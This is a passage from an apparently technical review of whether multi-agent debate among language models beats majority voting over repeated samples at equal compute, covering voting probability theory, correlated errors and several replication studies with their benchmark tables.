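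The main comparison allowed up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency drew 20 samples. Debate used 18 queries, with six agents that each answered once and revised twice. Reflexion used 19 queries, for ten attempts and nine reflections. The comparison used 100 questions from each of five datasets, which covered maths, common sense and multi-step factual reasoning.

At equal budgets, self-consistency usually beat debate and Reflexion on four of the five datasets and did about as well on the fifth, HotpotQA. Its advantage was larger when the budget was measured in tokens rather than queries, because agents have more to read in later debate rounds. The debate and self-consistency curves were identical for the first six queries, because both methods only collect independent answers up to that point. Once the agents began reading each other's answers, debate improved noticeably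 more slowly than self-consistency.

Self-consistency also beat the three prompting strategies in most cases. The exception was again HotpotQA, where Plan and Solve did better when combined with voting over its own answers. That gain came from a better prompt rather than from agents exchanging answers.

Tree of Thoughts was the clearest success. Wang and colleagues tested it on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. With GPT-4, the top answer from Tree of Thoughts was right on 74% of 100 puzzles, compared with 17% for a vote over 100 samples. The vote had stopped improving early, so more samples could not close the gap.

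Wang and colleagues conclude that Tree of Thoughts did considerably worse than simple sampling with GPT-3.5, but the results in their appendix are more mixed. Tree of Thoughts' top answer was right on 25% of the puzzles, while the vote among sampled answers was right on 4%. Sampling did better, by 46% to 35%, only when a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was correct. That count is reasonable for this game, since a program can check whether an expression equals 24, but not for questions without such a check.

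The Game of 24 results also show why dollar cost is a useful measure when a method mixes models. With GPT-4 both proposing and judging steps, 100 puzzles cost $159.87, and 76% had at least one correct attempt. Using GPT-3.5 as the judge reduced the cost to $33.53 and the share to 72%. Most of that saving would not show up if we counted only calls or tokens.

The tests used 100 questions per dataset, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, and small gaps between methods could be due to chance. The agreement across datasets is more convincing, and Wang and colleagues saw similar trends for debate and Reflexion with Mistral, Mixtral and Llama 2. Their results are good evidence that many gains reported at the time came from larger budgets, but the models tested are now several generations old, and today's models may behave differently.

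### Single budgets and whole curves

Comparing methods at only one budget can miss changes in their ranking or in the size of the gap between them. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) compared self-consistency with debate under a single token limit that covered both reading and writing. Self-consistency's lead was largest at tight limits and nearly disappeared at loose ones, so reporting only one of those limits would have been misleading about the other.

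*WybeCoder* (2026), which describes agents that write programs and prove them correct, shows how the best way to spend calls can change with the budget. For agents that work step by step, spending the calls on one long attempt was better than splitting them between two separate attempts only up to around 22 calls. For a multi-agent system that splits the proof into smaller goals, one long attempt was better up to around 1,200 calls. With a budget of 100 calls, the step-by-step agents should therefore start over partway through, while the multi-agent system should continue its first attempt.

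Plotting accuracy against compute shows how accurate each method is with a given amount of compute, and how much compute each needs to reach a given accuracy. The Pareto front contains the methods that no other tested method beats on both accuracy and compute. Drawing the curve for voting takes little extra compute, since an experimenter can generate 40 samples per question once and then calculate votes over smaller subsets of them.

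But a Pareto front can overstate the accuracy of methods with many settings. Debate can vary both agents and rounds, while self-consistency mainly varies the number of samples. If an experimenter tries 20 debate settings and four self-consistency settings on the same questions, debate has more chances to score well by luck. Choosing the settings on one set of questions and reporting accuracy on another removes that advantage.

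### The cost of tuning and search

Finding good settings also takes compute, and automatic multi-agent design can take a lot of it. Whether to count this compute depends on how many questions the finished system will answer. If a search uses S tokens and the system then answers N questions at c tokens each, the average is c + S/N tokens per question. A search that uses 10 million tokens adds 10,000 per question over 1,000 questions, which would about double the 9,900 tokens used by the debate above. Over a million questions, it adds only 10 per question. A system that designs a new workflow for every question can't spread its search across questions, so the whole search counts toward the compute for each answer.

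Nguyen and colleagues counted the tokens used for tuning when they compared ways of choosing the number of debating agents. Their own rule predicts the best number from tests of a single agent, while several alternatives need trial debates. Each method got the same allowance of one or two million tokens. That was enough to test a single agent on between 26 and 79 questions, but trial debates used so many tokens that they covered only one or two. On average, the new rule's choices were 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the best choice in hindsight, compared with 2.7 points for the best rule based on trial debates. The methods based on trial debates caught up as the allowance grew, and one of them overtook the new rule at the largest allowance.

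Even when a search adds little compute per question, the baseline should get a similar chance to improve. If researchers try hundreds of prompts and workflows for a multi-agent system and then compare the best one with an untuned vote, equal compute at answering time won't make the comparison fair. They could use the same amount of search compute to tune the single model's prompt, temperature and number of samples. Any remaining gain would then be much easier to attribute to the agents' interaction.

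## How much does voting over repeated samples gain, and where does it stop?

If voting over repeated samples improves accuracy a lot, a multi-agent method has little room to do better with the same compute. Simple probability predicts much of the gain and shows when extra votes stop helping or do harm.

### Two possible answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample is independently right with probability p. A majority of three is right if all three votes are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). With p = 0.6, the total is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. For any odd number of votes n, the probability is

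P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k votes are right. Nine votes give 0.733, the 73% in the earlier voting example. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785.

Two extra votes can change the outcome only if the first n votes split as evenly as possible and both new votes go to the losing side. If m = (n + 1)/2, the two extra votes change the accuracy by

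P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, m) × [p(1 − p)]ᵐ × (2p − 1).

With p = 0.6, the first four pairs of extra votes add 4.8, 3.5, 2.8 and 2.3 percentage points. Accuracy still approaches 100% with more votes, reaching about 98% at 101 votes.

When p is below one half, the last factor, 2p − 1, is negative and every extra pair of votes lowers accuracy, because voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to win even when it is wrong. In the same example, nine votes at p = 0.4 were therefore right only 27% of the time.

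### More than two answers

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than any other answer. A model that is right 40% of the time can therefore gain from voting if its mistakes are spread over several wrong answers. The last row of the table assumes six wrong answers with a probability of 10% each, and that ties are broken at random.

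| Right per sample | Wrong answers | 3 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | All the same | 65% | 73% |
| 40% | All the same | 35% | 27% |
| 40% | Spread over six | 47% | 74% |

Single-sample accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well voting will work. The probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the most common wrong one matters more. This margin is −20 points in the second row and +30 in the third.

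Choi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the vote's accuracy in terms of this margin, as a first step towards explaining why debate adds little to a vote. Let K be the number of possible answers, Δ the margin and N the number of independent samples. If Δ is positive and N is greater than K/Δ², then

P(vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

The right-hand side approaches 1 as N grows, so voting with enough samples will select the correct answer however small its lead. The proof compares each answer's share of the votes with its true probability. A wrong answer can win only if these differences add up to at least Δ, and a standard inequality limits how likely that is with N samples.

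The bound is too loose to predict accuracy at realistic numbers of samples. In the third row of the table, K is 7 and Δ is 0.3, so the bound doesn't apply below 78 samples. At 200 samples it guarantees only 31% accuracy, although voting over nine samples already reaches 74%.

### Correlated errors

Errors often fall on the same questions, which makes the votes less informative than their number suggests. The usual correction compares variances. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, let v be the variance of one score, and let r be the correlation between any two. The average of n scores then has variance v[1 + r(n − 1)]/n, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives for sampled reasoning paths. An average of m independent scores has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

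m = n/(1 + r(n − 1)).

With r = 0.2, nine votes are equivalent to 9/2.6, or about 3.5, independent votes. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 5 here, no matter how many votes are added.

Measured correlations can be much higher. Nguyen and colleagues estimated r from the initial answers of five open models on four tasks and got values from 0.34 to 0.80, which puts the ceiling between 1.3 and 2.9 effective votes. Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. It counted an error when a model disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, and found that the nine models were worth about two independent votes.

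Nine such votes may still be more accurate than two independent ones. The effective number of votes matches the variance of the average score, but a vote's accuracy depends on how often correct answers form a majority. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives an example in which all the agents copy a single answer with probability r and otherwise answer independently. If r = 0.2 and each answer is right 60% of the time, nine votes are right 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 73% = 71% of the time, and accuracy approaches 92% as votes are added. Five independent votes, the supposed ceiling, would be right only 68% of the time.

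Separate calls to one model cannot influence each other, but their answers are still correlated because questions differ in difficulty. Two answers to an easy question are both likely to be right, and two answers to a hard one are both likely to be wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the correlation r then measures how much the success rate varies between questions. If θ is the success rate on a question and s is its average over the test, r = Var(θ)/(s(1 − s)).

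Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 60% of the time on the rest. Then s = 0.75 and r = 0.12, so the ceiling of 1/r is about eight effective votes. That ceiling limits how precisely repeated samples can estimate the model's average accuracy. The vote's accuracy still approaches 100% with more samples, because the correct answer is the most common one on every question. In general, voting accuracy is limited by the share of questions where the model's most common answer is right, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. They conclude that voting gets close to this limit within a few dozen samples.

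### When more votes lower accuracy

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, show that accuracy can rise and then fall as more samples are added to a vote, when a test mixes easy and hard questions. They call a question easy if the correct answer is the model's most common one, and hard if a wrong answer is more common.

In the example below, each question has two possible answers. Half the questions are easy, with 80% of samples correct, and half are hard, with 40% correct.

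| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 63.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 26.7% | 62.3% |
| 17 | 99.7% | 19.9% | 59.8% |

At first, voting raises accuracy on the easy questions more than it lowers accuracy on the hard ones. But accuracy on the easy questions soon almost stops rising, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. Overall accuracy peaks at five votes, is lower than that of a single answer by 17 votes, and eventually approaches 50%.

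The step formula shows when this happens. Let p₁ be the success rate on easy questions, p₂ the rate on hard ones and α the share of easy questions. Accuracy rises at first if

α × p₁(1 − p₁)(2p₁ − 1) > (1 − α) × p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − 2p₂),

which holds in the example as long as more than a third of the questions are easy. It falls later if p₁ + p₂ > 1, because the hard questions are then closer to an even split and take longer to settle. (The theorem printed in the paper has the condition on α the wrong way round.) If p₁ + p₂ < 1, accuracy can instead fall first and then rise.

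Chen and colleagues observed these patterns with GPT-3.5. On AVERITEC, a set of 500 claims to check, accuracy first rose and then fell as they increased the number of calls from 2 to 1,000. On one hard claim, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a vote over many samples would almost always be wrong. In the slides for their conference talk, they class 47% of the questions in a physics test as hard, so accuracy on that test would settle near 53% with enough votes.

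This complicates compute matching, because a larger vote can be a weaker baseline. Suppose a debate scores 61% on the test in the table and uses as much compute as 17 samples. It beats the matched vote, which scores 59.8%, but loses to a vote over five samples, which uses less than a third as much compute. A single-model baseline should therefore be allowed to use less compute than the multi-agent system it is compared with. Chen and colleagues predicted the best number of votes from a small set of samples.

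### *More Agents Is All You Need*

*More Agents Is All You Need* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim that accuracy grows with the number of agents, but its method is voting. Each agent is a separate call with the same prompt, no agent reads another's answer, and a majority vote picks the result. For questions with short answers, this is self-consistency, except that the prompt need not ask for a chain of thought. Li and colleagues write that self-consistency inspired the method. Their contribution was to test it on more tasks and to combine it with other methods, for example by voting over the results of several debates.

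*More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) also counts each independent call as an agent, with up to 25 per question.

The table shows how accuracy changed in Li and colleagues' experiments between one sample and a vote over 40 samples. The chess task is to track pieces on a board.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Chess | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 35% → 59% | 3% → 9% | 14% → 18% | 42% → 51% |
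| Llama 2 70B | 54% → 74% | 5% → 11% | 12% → 13% | 55% → 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73% → 85% | 29% → 39% | 51% → 55% | 59% → 70% |

Every score rose by 1 to 24 points without any communication between agents. These gains are as large as many that early multi-agent papers reported over a single response.

Li and colleagues also emphasise that a small model can overtake a large one. On GSM8K, the 13-billion-parameter Llama needed about 15 samples to match one answer from the 70-billion-parameter version. If the answers are equally long, those 15 samples take nearly three times as many operations as the one answer, so the larger model was more efficient in this case. Voting also raised the larger model's accuracy, to 74%.

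The claim that harder tasks gain more depends on measuring gains in relative terms. The 13B model's score tripled on MATH, but only from 3% to 9%, a gain of 6 points. On GSM8K it rose by 69%, which was 24 points.

In a more careful test, GPT-3.5 had to add up products of random integers. As the integers got larger, the gain from voting over 40 samples first grew and then shrank. The jury calculation predicts this pattern, because voting can add little on easy problems, and on very hard ones the correct answer may no longer be the most common.

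The paper's comparison with debate is biased toward voting, the opposite of the bias in the early debate papers. With GPT-3.5, the 40-sample vote beat a single run of Du's debate on all five tasks, scoring 70% against 56% on MMLU. But 40 samples may well have used more compute than one debate, and the paper's table of token use omits debate. On GSM8K, a vote over ten complete debates scored 85%, the same as the vote over 40 plain samples.

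### Free text and code

Even for maths, the vote-counting program may have to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. Code is harder, because two programs can do the same thing with different text, and two summaries of an article will almost never match. When Choi and colleagues tested debate on summaries, they reported the best agent's score instead of a vote. A user couldn't select that agent without a reference summary to score against.

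For code, Li and colleagues used similarity scores instead of exact matches between answers. Their method compares each sample with all the others and returns the one with the highest total similarity, V(sᵢ) = Σ sim(sᵢ, sⱼ) over all j ≠ i. If sim is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, this is an ordinary majority vote. They measured similarity with BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts shared sequences of words. With 40 samples, the method raised GPT-3.5's score on HumanEval from 67% to 73%. However, similar text is only a rough sign of correct code, since one wrong symbol can break a program that otherwise resembles the rest.

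A model can also judge the samples. In the Filter-Vote method that Chen and colleagues studied, a model checks each answer, and the vote includes only the answers it accepts, or all of them if it accepts none. Best-of-n, which also works for free text, returns the answer that a separately trained scoring model rates highest. Both methods depend on the quality of the judge, and the judge's compute should count toward the compute budget.

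If a task comes with an automatic check, such as unit tests or a proof checker, one correct sample is enough, even if it isn't the most common answer. If a model is right 34% of the time, as on the hard AVERITEC claim, at least one of nine independent samples is right 98% of the time. Bay and Yearick caution that a limited set of tests can pass a wrong program. But with a reliable checker, repeated sampling can eventually solve every problem the model has any chance of getting right.

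## What happened when debate was re-run against repeated sampling?

The early debate papers either didn't compare debate with a vote over repeated samples or gave the vote fewer responses than the debate. Other researchers have since run the matched comparison many times, and debate has usually tied or lost.

### Debate on the full GSM8K test

Huang and colleagues repeated Du's GSM8K experiment with the same prompts, three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate. They used all 1,319 test questions instead of 100 and added votes over six and nine answers.

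| Responses | Vote over independent answers | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% (no vote) | |
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

After two rounds, the debate scored 6.3 points higher than a single response, so the original result held up. It also beat the three-answer vote that Du and colleagues had used as a baseline, but only by half a point. A nine-answer vote scored 11.5 points higher than a single response, so having agents exchange answers instead reduced the gain by 5.2 points. The second round of debate added three responses without improving accuracy, while adding three more answers to the vote improved it by 2.9 points.

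Measuring compute by the number of responses slightly favours debate, because it leaves out the compute agents use to read each other's answers. Huang and colleagues argue that debate is a kind of vote in which the model chooses the final answer, instead of the most common answer winning. In this test, choosing the most common answer was more accurate.

### How much of the gap could be luck?

A different set of test questions would have given slightly different scores. If two methods have accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

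1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n].

At nine responses, p₁ = 0.882 and p₂ = 0.830, so the two terms sum to 0.104 + 0.141 = 0.245. With 1,319 questions, the margin is 2.7 points, about half of the 5.2-point gap. With 100 questions, it would be 9.7 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. The margin falls to 5.2 points at about 350 questions. Du and colleagues' own four-point lead over a three-answer vote, measured on 100 questions, has a margin of about 10 points.

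At six responses the gap is 2.1 points and the margin is 2.8, so this difference could be luck. But the formula treats the two scores as if they came from different questions. Here both methods answered the same ones, and they probably got mostly the same ones right, which makes the difference between them less noisy. If b is the share of questions that only the vote gets right and c is the share that only the debate gets right, the margin is

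1.96 × √[(b + c − (b − c)²)/n].

The 2.1-point gap would exceed this margin if b + c were below about 15%. That is plausible for two methods that are each right about 84% of the time, but checking it requires the results for each question.

### Best settings and tuned agreement

Debate might do better on other tasks or with other settings. In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on seven datasets. Three contained medical questions, and the others included GPQA (hard science questions), Liang's CIAR and a chess task. They compared three debate methods (Du's, Liang's and ChatEval) with a single agent, self-consistency and two other methods that combine several answers without a debate.

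The comparison did not match compute. By its reported costs, self-consistency cost as much as five single answers, and Du's debate cost as much as four to twelve. It also included twelve settings of Du's debate and at most four of self-consistency, then reported each method's best score. The extra settings and compute both favoured debate.

Even so, debate had no reliable advantage over self-consistency. The best version of Du's debate beat the best version of self-consistency on two datasets, tied on two and lost on three. Its larger win was on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, by 64% to 60%. But Medprompt, which combines answers to randomised versions of the question, scored 65% there at the same cost as self-consistency. Debate's other win was by 27% to 24% on GPQA, where random guessing would score about 25%.

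Liang's method also lost its advantage on CIAR, scoring 52% to self-consistency's 56%, a difference of two questions. This is weak evidence against the method, since Smit and colleagues used only 50 of the CIAR questions and gave the model two answers to choose from.

A user can't know in advance which settings will work best on a new task, so Smit and colleagues chose each method's settings on two datasets and tested them on a third of the same kind. On the medical questions, every method except Liang's beat the single agent, and self-consistency and Medprompt did best. On the other datasets in this test, only self-consistency and Liang's method beat the single agent.

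How often agents were told to agree with each other mattered far more than the other settings. Liang's method instructs its second debater to disagree with the first, even when the first is right. Smit and colleagues instead told agents to agree with the others a given percentage of the time. On 376 MedQA questions, raising this percentage improved Liang's method by about 15% and Du's by about 5%, but hardly affected ChatEval. At 90%, Liang's method went from worst to best on the full MedQA set, ahead of Medprompt and self-consistency.

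This is a reason not to judge debate by its default settings. However, the 376 tuning questions came from MedQA, so the final test wasn't fully separate from the tuning. The setting also worked with GPT-4 but not with Mixtral, an open model. On CIAR, where the intuitive answer is usually wrong, more disagreement helped. Debate in which agents agree 90% of the time is also very different from the adversarial debate that Liang and colleagues proposed.

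### Five debate methods on nine benchmarks

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, ran a broader test at about six calls per question. They tested the methods of Du and of Liang, along with ChatEval, AgentVerse and Exchange-of-Thought, on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, maths and programming. In Exchange-of-Thought, agents with different personas also see how consistent each other's answers have been. The test used four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

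No debate method was significantly better than a single chain of thought in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and Liang's never was. But Zhang and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o-mini, the debate methods beat direct prompting in 34 of 45 comparisons. This reproduces the gains in the early papers and shows how much those gains depended on a weak baseline.

The prompts explain part of the result, though. Zhang and colleagues told the single agent to think step by step, but Du's debate and ChatEval did not include that instruction. They added it in a separate experiment. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores on the seven benchmarks where they could use a vote.

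| Benchmark | One chain of thought | Self-consistency | Du's debate | Du's debate, told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.7% | 82.1% | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.8% | 66.3% | 62.8% | 65.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 82.9% | 83.8% | 80.7% | 83.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 93.5% | 93.9% | 90.8% | 93.7% |
| AGIEval | 66.4% | 67.1% | 64.3% | 66.8% |
| GSM8K | 93.6% | 95.7% | 94.9% | 94.7% |
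| MATH | 72.9% | 74.0% | 75.4% | 75.4% |

With the instruction, Du's debate beat a single chain of thought on all seven of these benchmarks and on one of the two programming tests. So debate's earlier losses to a single chain of thought came largely from the prompts, at least for this model and method. The finding that self-consistency beats debate holds up better, because self-consistency still beat the improved debate on five of the seven benchmarks, though mostly by a point or less.

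Some of the other losses have little to do with debate. With the smaller Llama, AgentVerse scored 13% on MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%, most likely because the model couldn't follow the complicated format. AgentVerse's best result was on HumanEval with GPT-4o-mini, where it beat chain of thought by 85.6% to 78.1%. That is also a poor test of debate, because only AgentVerse could run its programs and see the results.

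Debate did better with Llama 3.1 70B. Du's version scored higher than self-consistency on six of seven benchmarks, even without the step-by-step instruction. The biggest lead was on GSM8K, by 88.3% to 83.2%, but something is wrong with that baseline, because a single chain of thought scored 92.1%. A majority vote gets a question wrong only if at most half of its samples are right. If the vote scores 83.2%, its samples can be right at most 83.2 + 16.8/2 = 91.6% of the time, and only if every question it missed was an exact tie. That is still below 92.1%, so something besides the voting must have differed, perhaps how the program extracted the answers. Of the other five leads, the one on MMLU-Pro was 3.9 points and the rest ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points.

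### Can anyone predict which questions need debate?

Debate may help on some questions and hurt on others, so Hu and colleagues looked for a way to use it selectively. They compared a three-answer vote with a seven-call debate, each limited to 960 generated tokens. On MuSiQue, debate scored 3.4 points higher than the vote with Llama 3.1 8B and 2.0 points lower with Ministral 3 8B.

On GSM8K, Ministral scored 79.3% with debate and 74.7% with the vote, but 90.7% with a single answer at temperature 0. The vote used answers sampled at temperature 0.7, which seems to have been too high for this model's arithmetic. Poor tuning of either method can therefore make the other look good.

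The table divides the 300 MuSiQue questions by how far the three votes agreed.

| The three votes | Llama: questions | Only debate right | Only vote right | Ministral: questions | Only debate right | Only vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 | 98 | 5 | 8 |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 | 109 | 8 | 16 |
| All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 | 93 | 14 | 9 |

With Llama, debate got 47 questions right that the vote got wrong, and the vote got 37 right that debate got wrong. The second margin formula above gives a margin of about 6 percentage points for debate's ten-question lead, so the lead could well be luck.

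Debate had a net advantage only when all three votes differed. Hu and colleagues therefore tested a rule that starts a debate only in those cases. It scored 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral, which is 1.3 and 1.7 points above the better of the two methods used on every question. Both intervals include zero. The rule also misses most of the questions where debate helps, because at least two votes agreed on 31 of Llama's 47. (The paper's abstract describes these 31 as unanimous, but only 17 were.)

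Hu and colleagues then took the 127 questions with unanimous votes and asked Llama to give one reason its answer might be wrong and decide whether to change it. Llama changed its answer every time, including the 66 times it had been right, so the test was useless for deciding when to debate.

A perfect choice between vote and debate on each question would have scored 56.0% with Llama, 12.3 points more than always debating. This gain may overstate how many questions need a debate. A perfect choice between two runs of the same vote would also beat either run, because random sampling makes each run right on some questions that the other gets wrong. When three votes all differ, there is no majority, and the obvious alternative to a seven-call debate would be to draw four more samples, which Hu and colleagues did not test.

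### Nine votes against three debating agents

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared debate with repeated sampling on 23 open models from eleven developers. In the debate, three copies of a model each answered and then revised twice, giving nine responses. The control was a vote over nine independent samples. Each score below is an average over the 23 models, on 100 questions per task.

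| Task | Single agent | Debate | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate again beat a single agent, but the vote matched debate on three tasks and beat it on CommonsenseQA by a statistically significant 2.3 points. Debate did even worse on this benchmark in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), where it always lowered accuracy compared with a vote over the agents' initial answers.

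Debate and repeated sampling generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long. A vote matched to debate on total tokens would have had about 30 samples.

Results for individual models varied much more than the averages. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B scored 55% with debate and 40% with the vote, while Llama 3.2 3B scored 78% with debate and 85% with the vote. A researcher who tested only one of these models could have concluded that either method was better, depending on the model.

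Ferreira and colleagues also had the models write biographies of computer scientists and used other models to check the claims. Of the claims that could be checked, 64.6% were correct for independent sampling and 55.6% for debate. This evidence is weaker because they pooled claims from nine biographies in one case and three in the other, and a user normally wants only one.

#### Debates that ran out of room

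In the first runs by Ferreira and colleagues, debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points on average. Most of that deficit came from a technical fault. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and a debate transcript grows with every round. Five models that write long reasoning filled their windows and returned empty answers, which the program marked as wrong. When the team re-ran the affected debates with a window of about 131,000 tokens, the average deficit fell to 0.06 points.

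This raises doubts about other negative results, especially for models that reason at length. In their earlier budget-aware comparison, Wang and colleagues couldn't give debate the same budget as voting on Llama 2 70B because the model's context window held only about 4,000 tokens. Short context windows are less of a concern for Huang and colleagues' experiment, because GSM8K solutions are short.

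#### Extra rounds and mixed teams

Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of debate rounds for ten teams, each made of three different models. Average accuracy was 84.6% with a vote over the initial answers, 87.2% after one exchange, and between 87.0% and 87.5% after two, three or four. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy peaked after the first exchange and then declined.

The first exchange also raised the number of responses from three to six, so the 2.6-point gain may not be due to reading other agents' answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested this with a control in which each agent revises its own answer without seeing the others'. On hard MMLU subjects, this isolated revision matched or beat debate for all three models tested.

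Debate is promising for teams of different models because the models may have different knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that mixing two models improved the debate methods they tested. A fair control is a vote over samples from the same mixture, and Ferreira and colleagues ran one for 80 teams of three different models. The debates averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%. Voting's lead of 1.04 points had a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.61, and its lead on a second set of questions was 0.93 points.

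Mixing models did help in another way. In 19 cases, a debating team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least ten points. Debate gained an average of 13.5 points over the best member in these cases, but the vote gained 16.4, so most or all of the benefit came from pooling the models' answers.

Larger teams did better against their controls. Teams of five agents drawn from four models tied with a vote over 15 samples, and one version won by 2.8 points on MMLU. But that win was one of 20 comparisons between mixed teams and votes, and at the 95% level about one in 20 would look significant by chance.

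### Tuning, harder questions and stronger models

Defenders of debate can fairly object that these studies used untuned debates. The later work answers this for the number of agents and rounds. Zhang and colleagues tried up to nine agents and four rounds, and with one exception the extra compute did not turn a loss to chain of thought into a win. Ferreira and colleagues also gave the agents personas, which lowered the average from 84.4% to 81.9%. (Their personas were deliberately extreme, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, so more sensible ones might do less harm.)

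The effect of wording in debate prompts is less settled. Smit and colleagues' agreement setting and Zhang and colleagues' step-by-step instruction both made large differences, but neither later study tuned prompts this way.

Ferreira and colleagues also addressed the objection that the benchmarks are too easy to show what debate can do. They tested all 23 models on GPQA Diamond, a particularly hard part of GPQA. Debate initially led the vote by 3.2 points, which was not statistically significant. They then found that a limit of 4,096 thinking tokens on eight reasoning models had cut off many of the vote's answers. With the limit raised to 40,960, the vote scored 54.9%, debate 54.3% and a single agent 49.1%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the vote led debate by 62.8% to 60.8%.

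So harder exam questions don't seem to favour debate. But these questions all have short answers, and one model can attempt each question in one go. Ferreira and colleagues did not test programming, and none of these results covers long tasks where agents could divide the work.

The weakest part of this evidence is the choice of models. Huang and colleagues relied on GPT-3.5, as did Smit and colleagues for most of their tests. Ferreira and colleagues used newer models, but the largest has 109 billion parameters and uses only 17 billion of them for each token. They argue that frontier models already score so highly on standard benchmarks that debate has nothing to improve. That is a good reason to test those models on harder problems, but it doesn't show that debate would fail on such problems.

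Results with somewhat larger models are mixed. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared debate with a matched vote using Llama 3.3 70B. On 98 multi-step factual questions without misinformation, debate scored 2 points lower, with an interval from 8 points lower to 3 points higher. *MADIAVE* (2025) tested GPT-4o on inferring unstated product attributes, and there debate did better. With ten calls each, debate scored 87.9% and a majority vote 86.7%, although debate also used more input text.

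Ferreira and colleagues' results with mixed teams also hint that stronger models may get more out of debate. Teams of only strong models beat their matched vote by 0.44 points, a small but statistically significant lead, while every other combination of strong, middling and weak models trailed. None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2026, so it is unknown whether that lead would grow, shrink or disappear with the best current models.

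## Why does exchanging answers add so little to a vote?

Choi and colleagues compared debate with a vote on the agents' initial answers, using teams of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B on seven benchmarks. The debates lasted two, three or five rounds and took three forms. In decentralized debates each agent read all the other agents' answers, in sparse debates it read only some of them, and in centralized debates a central agent merged the answers.

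| Method | Responses | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote over the initial answers | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best of nine debate versions | 15 | 73.8% | 69.9% |

The vote won with a third of the responses, even though debate had nine chances to produce a good average.

But Qwen's result depends heavily on arithmetic. On 100 arithmetic problems, the vote scored 99% and the best debate version (decentralized, two rounds) scored 76%. Without that task, the vote averages 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. Debate did better by 1.0 to 2.7 points on medicine, formal logic, common sense and picking the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The win on picking replies means little, because both methods scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Llama's vote still leads by 2.3 points without the arithmetic, and its best debate version won only on picking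 replies.

Choi and colleagues found similar ties with stronger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate scored 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate came within a point of the vote on all four tasks they tried. Giving the Qwen agents different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist, helped on the medical questions, where debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%. On GSM8K, a vote among personas still beat debate, 93.7% to 89.0%.

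The method used to extract answers from agents' responses can change whether debate or voting scores higher. On GSM8K, Choi and colleagues got 75.3% for debate and 67.0% for the vote using the extraction method from Du's original debate code. When they told every agent to put its final answer in a fixed format, they got 88.7% for debate and 94.0% for the vote. The first method had marked many correct answers wrong, which lowered the vote's score more than the debate's.

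### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model of how agents change their minds. Each agent has a positive weight for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. To respond, the agent draws answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution centered on these shares, then uses those probabilities to draw an answer. Overall, the chance that it gives an answer equals its belief in that answer.

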